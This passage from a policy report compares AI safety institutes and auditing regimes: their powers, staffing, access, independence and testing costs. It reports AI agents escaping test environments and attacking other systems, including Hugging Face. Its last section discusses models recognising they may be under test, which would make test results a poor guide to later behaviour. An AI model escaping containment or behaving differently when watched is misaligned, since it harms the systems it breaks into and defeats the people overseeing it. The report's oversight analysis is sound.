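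The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same person sets the standard and judges the result, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict them from working for AI companies. The agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, since none are public and a place on the list gives a company early use of the most advanced models.

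An extra assessor would take time and money, as the federation accepts, and 30 days is already short. The experiment in Gujarat still gives some reason to think it would be worthwhile, because rechecks were part of the reform that made auditors more honest. The research centres could recheck a sample of models without delaying every release.

The order also covers only the danger of hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone grow a dangerous virus would not count as a covered frontier model. Civilian testers at CAISI could check for that ability, but with $10 million a year they would have to be selective about what they test.

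### Does closeness to the White House help?

The news site The Information reported that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (cited in Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the president's science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The commerce secretary had invited both men to help run the centre about six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts rest on unnamed sources.

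A White House official told The Information that there had been problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes AI decisions. Others who favour the move think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it lacks. Its findings would also be more useful if they reached officials who could act on them.

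Critics worry that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions on subjects such as cyber security and biological weapons, and that officials could soften or bury its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that she hopes nonpartisan or bipartisan experts will be put in charge. The administration also has an interest in the results, since a damaging report on an American model would not help its stated aim of American leadership in AI.

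The British institute is close to its head of government too. In September its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the prime minister's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). But at Burnham's request, the institute published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had written to brief him on the growing risks. Other people can therefore compare the government's decisions with the evidence it had.

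The critics therefore have the better case at present, mainly because the American centre has stopped publishing reports. It is less clear that the White House made it stop. The reports had ended by August, after Kratsios and Cairncross had begun to help run the centre but before the request to report informally. The centre was also losing directors and staff in those months, which could also explain why the reports ended. If it starts publishing again and criticises an American model, the supporters will have a much stronger argument.

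### The EU AI Office

The EU's office has the powers that the other two lack. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the European Commission, the EU executive body that includes the office, and must test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The office mainly checks whether companies have done this, and most large developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply.

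Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they don't settle a question, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also ask for access to the model's source code, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can also be fined for refusing access.

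The office may not have enough people to use all this. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. One unit works on AI safety, while others promote AI research, robotics and the use of AI in European industry. The Commission hired many of the technical specialists on temporary contracts. In 2025 it also offered contractors about €9 million to develop tests for dangers such as chemical weapons, cyber attacks and loss of human control.

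Buying tests from contractors is a reasonable way to start, and Inspect is free. But the office needs staff who can judge whether a contractor's test is good and whether a company's explanation of a bad result is plausible. Bank supervisors lacked that ability before 2008. Of the two invented home battery regulators described earlier, the office is closer to the one with wide powers and no chemist, though it does have some technical experts.

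The European Commission's inspection capacity may face its first serious test very soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to Euronews, the Commission had already asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models.

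The investigations would be difficult both legally and technically. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents, which would leave the office with no authority over the activity that went wrong. Even if the office does have authority, its staff will have to reconstruct what agents did over hours or days, mostly from records that the companies hold. Fining a company for missing paperwork would be much easier, but it would show little about whether the office can judge a model.

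### Smaller institutes and American states

Britain helped several other countries set up similar bodies, and in November 2024 ten members, including the EU, formed an international network. Most of the other institutes are far smaller than Britain's. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years. Singapore based its institute at a university. France coordinates existing laboratories and its cyber security agency instead of creating a new agency. South Korea wrote its institute into a general AI law that took effect in January 2026.

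AI safety institutes could not each test every new model, and trying would be wasteful. They have run joint exercises in which several countries test the same models, for example in different languages. These exercises help small institutes learn a common method, but leave them relying on larger members for early access to models. Even Britain lost that access for a time.

California and New York rely on disclosure instead. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law creates an office inside the state's financial regulator and requires incident reports within 72 hours. The law's main duties start in 2027.

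Neither state has a laboratory for testing models. Their officials can compare a company's promises with its later reports, but they depend on the company to report. NIH oversaw gene splicing in a similar way, except that the states can penalise a company that takes no public money. A June 2026 draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have overridden many state AI laws. By December, Trahan had a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to the newsletter Transformer.

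### Scores on the seven conditions

The table shows how the three main bodies score on the conditions used for the historical cases. The scores are judgments about organisations that are still changing, so a score could be out of date within months.

| Condition | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Tested method first | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access without goodwill | No | Partly | Yes |
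| Money grows with industry | No | No | No |
| Keeps its experts | Partly | No | Unclear |
| Does not promote the industry | Partly | No | No |
| Someone needs the assurance | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The EU is best placed to count the models it might inspect because developers must notify it of their largest ones. Britain and the United States can count the models that companies release, but they have no legal right to a list of those still in development. That matters because the agent incidents of 2026 happened during testing and development. The public learned of them because the organisations responsible reported them, much as people rather than inspections revealed breaches of the gene-splicing rules.

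The British institute comes closest to having a tested method. It can run the same test on successive models, and its tests have found real faults. Nobody yet knows how well those tests predict what a model will do outside them, so the institute's score is only "partly". The NSA may have very good tests for hacking, but they are secret, so its score can be no better than "unclear". The EU gets the same score because it has not yet had to use its methods in a contested case.

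The American score on access needs some explanation. The centre cannot compel developers to give it access, and they take part in the June order voluntarily. But the White House has shown that companies find its requests hard to refuse. According to Bloomberg, it also blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A government with that much influence could probably get its testers in even without a law requiring access. But the White House controls that influence, and can also use it to keep testers out.

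No country has tied its AI safety institute's budget to the size of the AI industry. The British budget is growing because ministers chose to raise it, and they could choose differently. Congress sets the American budget and has so far approved an eighth as much as Britain has.

Britain's institute seems to keep its experts better than the US institute does, at least the senior ones, though its lower pay will always put it at risk of losing them to the companies it tests. The EU's temporary contracts could cause trouble in a few years, as fixed terms have for other inspectorates.

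All three governments want to promote AI as well as check it. The British institute is somewhat removed from promotion because its own job is research and testing, so it is rated "partly". But its government is also a customer and partner of the industry. The package that gave the institute £120 million included a new biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, another developer whose models it may need to criticise. These arrangements bring expertise and computing power but give the government more to lose from a public dispute with the companies. The American centre has "innovation" in its name, and the EU office runs programmes to spread the use of AI.

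Governments need accurate assessments of what an AI model could do to their computer systems, and businesses that build on the model need to know its faults. Developers want to show that somebody competent has checked their work, which is probably why they let the British institute examine their models. But they also compete to release models quickly, and a favourable report helps them nearly as much as an accurate one unless their customers can tell the difference. They do not yet face a threat as immediate as the ban that British fertility doctors feared in the 1980s, though the EU could now restrict a model if it found good enough reason.

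## How many people, and what access, would AI inspection need?

Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, and the other two main bodies probably have fewer people who can test a model. Nobody has run an AI inspectorate long enough to know whether 100 is more than enough or far too few. Stein and colleagues made the most direct attempt to estimate the number needed, borrowing a figure from other industries.

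### Scaling up from aircraft and reactors

Stein and colleagues studied eight American auditing regimes and one European one, the EU's oversight of large online platforms. For each, they used staffing plans and budget documents to count the public employees who collect or judge evidence about firms, in full-time equivalents (FTE, one person's full-time work for a year). They divided each count by the industry's yearly revenue and multiplied by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024. The table shows six of the regimes.

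| Regime | Public staff | Revenue used | Staff per $1 billion | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security of nuclear plants | 36 | $0.36 billion | 66.67 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 28.92 | 600 to 900 |
| Cyber security of the power grid | 11 | $0.81 billion | 13.58 | 250 to 400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $185 billion | 6.54 | 100 to 200 |
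| Credit ratings | 30 | $161 billion | 0.19 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 2 | $145 billion | About 0 | Under 30 |

The regimes at the top of the table cover industries that are more dangerous and have fewer firms, and the government does more of the checking itself. Stein and colleagues think advanced AI may belong in this group, so they conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of people.

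They describe their figures as rough first approximations and warn that the size of the AI industry may not track the demand for audits. The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. At aviation's ratio, that would call for about 2,900 inspectors, four times the 2024 estimate. (Todd's figure covers worldwide sales and the 2024 one only American sales, but revenue has still grown.) The number of companies at the frontier has hardly changed, though, and the Institute for Security and Technology puts it at roughly five.

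An estimate that scales inspectors with revenue also depends on how revenue is counted. In October 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion lower than the $70 billion many outlets had quoted, because the larger figure counted sales through partners in full. At aviation's ratio of inspectors to revenue, the correction lowers the estimate by about 580 inspectors.

The choice of divisor matters even more. For nuclear cyber security, Stein and colleagues used the estimated sales of security products to American nuclear plants, a tiny market compared with the tens of billions of dollars' worth of electricity the plants sell each year. If the divisor were $40 billion, the same 36 people would scale to an AI inspectorate of 23. The published ratio also doesn't match the published inputs, since 36 people over $0.36 billion is 100 per billion, which would raise the estimate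 to 2,500.

The aviation figure has a similar problem. About 1,370 of the 1,822 people certify and inspect airlines, pilots and repair shops, but the $63 billion comes from sales of commercial aircraft. The documents did not break staff down by task, so the researchers split each office's total evenly among its duties. By that method, about 450 people oversee the design and manufacture of aircraft, the work most like testing a model before release. Counting only them cuts the aviation estimate from about 720 to 180.

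### Counting the tests instead

Stein and colleagues checked their answer by estimating the work needed to audit one model. They sent a worksheet to specialists and got 11 replies, three from AI companies, three from regulators' testing teams, two from academics and three from non-profit testers. The replies suggested that within one to three years, if the risks proved serious, each of the four most demanding kinds of test would take 10 to 100 people for a month. In these tests, weapons experts probe the model, engineers give it extra tools to find out what it can do, and researchers study how people use it and how it affects society. Judging the results would take another 3 to 20 people for a month, and managing the project 2 to 5.

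That adds up to between 45 and 425 person-months per model. An inspectorate that tested 20 models a year at this depth would need between 75 and 710 staff. Adding up all the low guesses and all the high ones exaggerates the spread, but even a narrower range would not show whether Britain's institute is already big enough. Several respondents audit AI for a living and may see more need for auditors than others would.

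The advantage of this method is that staffing grows with the number of models and the depth of testing, regardless of what the companies earn. Both methods leave out the people who develop new tests. That omission is fairly harmless in aviation, where engineers worked out most of the tests long ago, but an AI inspectorate has to invent many of its own, and its tests would soon be out of date if it hired only enough people to run them.

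### Boeing's 1,500 and the FAA's 45

Counting public staff also misleads when a regulator delegates its work. The FAA lets some manufacturers choose and pay engineers who approve parts of the manufacturers' own aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The US House transportation committee found in its 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX that about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people, or one for every 33 Boeing employees.

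The MAX had new software that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor failed. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency.

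More FAA staff might have asked better questions, but they would still have needed the simulator result, which Boeing held. So the case is at least as much about access as headcount. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual engineers whom manufacturers choose for this work.

The aviation row above excludes the 1,500 Boeing employees. Including them would raise the estimate for AI from about 720 people to 1,300. The row for company accounts leaves out even more people. It counts only the two SEC officials who deal with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that Congress created in 2002 to inspect accounting firms. The board itself has employed several hundred people, and the accounting firms employ many thousands. The "under 30" figure therefore greatly understates the staff that private auditing needs.

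### Inspectors who live near the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took the opposite approach from the FAA. In the late 1970s it began stationing its own inspectors at reactor sites, and after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 it extended the practice to every operating plant. Most sites have at least two of these resident inspectors, who have offices at the plant and can go almost anywhere in it without an escort. On an ordinary day, an inspector visits the control room, reads the overnight log, sits in on the operator's planning meeting and watches a repair or safety test to see whether the crew follows the procedure. Specialists in subjects such as fire protection and cyber security come from other offices for longer inspections.

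This takes surprisingly few people. The United States has reactors at about 55 sites, so two residents at each comes to roughly 110.

An inspector who works beside the same crew every day may start to see problems the way the crew does. The NRC therefore normally moves resident inspectors to another site after seven years at most. It also bars its staff from owning shares in the companies they regulate. Residents report to a regional office, where someone who doesn't know the crew reads the findings. The drawback of each move is that a new resident has to learn the plant.

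Inspectors on site can still miss a fault. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. GAO concluded in 2004 that some NRC staff had seen signs of the leak without recognising what they meant.

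### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026 three members of the US Congress proposed something similar for AI. Under the discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

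Testing before internal use would be a considerable change, because none of the three main institutes has a clear right to look at models still in development. The draft would also let the federal testing centre require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Inspectors who visited only before a release could hardly check such a limit, but an inspector at the company every day might be able to.

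Even four resident inspectors at each of roughly five companies would total only 20 people. Like the NRC's resident inspectors, they would need a much larger office to support them by developing and running tests.

Inspecting AI companies would differ from inspecting reactors in other ways. A resident at a nuclear plant checks the work against a licence that specifies how the plant must run, while an evaluator at an AI company would have no comparable agreed standard until the government wrote one. Rotating evaluators would also be harder. Seven years is more than twice as long as any AI safety institute has existed, so an evaluator would probably have to move every year or so. With five companies to choose from, each move would take one company's secrets to a direct competitor, and the companies would surely object. They might also offer the evaluator a job at a salary the government could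 not match.

The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the biggest problem with the act, which they consider the strongest of the three main federal bills. The government could use the time to hire and train people, as the chemical weapons commission used its 180 days, but only if Congress paid for that in advance.

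### Accredited private auditors

The other two federal bills, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organisations to do the checking. In a briefing on an earlier version of Trahan's bill, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) argues that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Each large developer would have to hire at least one government-licensed verifier. According to a later summary from Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of licensing and overseeing verifiers, with 180 days to make the rules.

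*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for AI inspection. It proposes that auditors examine the whole company, because a dangerous model can do harm before anyone outside has used it, and a thief may steal one that passed every test. Auditors would see the model's internal workings, how the company trained it and how the company divides its computing power. They would also read internal records and interview staff. To protect secrets, some of this could happen on company premises, with only part of the audit team seeing the most sensitive material.

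Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and no audit today goes beyond this level. At the second level, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

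The obvious objection to private auditors is that the company they audit pays them. In Gujarat, factories that hired their own auditors got reports that passed illegal pollution as legal. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditor. They also want accreditation and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting board, that could strike firms off. But they leave other ways of paying auditors as something to explore urgently, so payment, which the Gujarat reform changed, is the least developed part of their plan. The FRONTIER Act would have GAO report every year on whether the audit industry remains independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. These reports would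 be useful, but they would probably find a problem only after auditors had been approving models for some time.

Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that audit or insure AI and would gain business from its proposals. This interest does not make the argument wrong, and these authors know better than most what current audits miss.

Private auditing makes most sense when there are too many products for officials to check, as with radio devices. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five companies to assess, the government could be faster and more independent than private assessors, who would first have to be recruited, licensed and supervised. Supporters of private auditors could reply that the government has had trouble keeping even one director for its testing centre, and that a private market could grow faster than a government team if the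 number of developers rose.

Stein and colleagues recommend that officials, or auditors they appoint, run the tests that involve serious dangers, sensitive information or a model's internal workings. Private firms could take on standard benchmarks and most checks of management and security, under government supervision. This seems the most sensible plan, because it puts scarce public experts where a leak or a lenient auditor would do the most harm. It would still fail if officials handed the difficult tests to private firms whenever they were short of staff, as the FAA's arrangement with Boeing suggests they might.

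American developers may get private auditors before Congress decides. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given them until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The Massachusetts senate has passed a requirement for independent tests of the most capable models, but the house version of the bill omits it. The two chambers have until 5 January to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

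### What an informative test costs

An AI inspectorate also has to pay for computing power, and the bill is rising. Testers usually limit how many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) an AI agent may use on a task. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes what happened when the institute's researchers raised that limit.

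Agents solved about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. On public tests of software engineering, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores by about 25%. The effect was greater for newer models. The institute also estimated the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. That length was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models from the past year, improvement also looked about 60% faster at the higher limit. The institute's earlier estimate, that this length doubles roughly every five months, came from tests with the 2.5 million limit.

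An inspector with a small budget can therefore pass a model as harmless when the model only ran out of tokens. The number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in line with the time it would take a person, so an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. Suppose a tester runs 78 tasks ten times each, pays $5 per million tokens, and every attempt uses its full allowance. The test costs about $10,000 at 2.5 million tokens per attempt and $195,000 at 50 million. With week-long tasks that take a billion tokens per attempt, testing one model for one kind of danger costs $3.9 million, more than a third of what the American centre may spend in a year.

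Companies could give inspectors free computing power, but then the company being tested would control how thorough the test was. Token prices keep falling, and the institute is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. More tokens don't always help. For example, on a set of healthcare questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual token limit. The institute suspects that extra computing power matters most where an agent can check its own work, as in hacking and programming. When the briefing came out, MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted its warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

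### Models that consider they may be under test

The other difficulty, which money does not solve, is that a product may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's cars did so on the test rollers because engineers had programmed them to. An AI model may work out for itself that it is probably in a test, and AISI has found that recent models often consider the possibility. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

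A model that considers it may be under test may not behave differently, but inspectors can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour afterwards. More staff running the same tests would not remove that doubt. The university team that caught Volkswagen measured the cars on the road, and the nearest equivalent for AI is to examine records of what models do in ordinary use, including inside the companies that build them. Evaluators or auditors with access to these records, which the companies hold, could compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. An institute that receives a model only for a few weeks before release cannot make that comparison.
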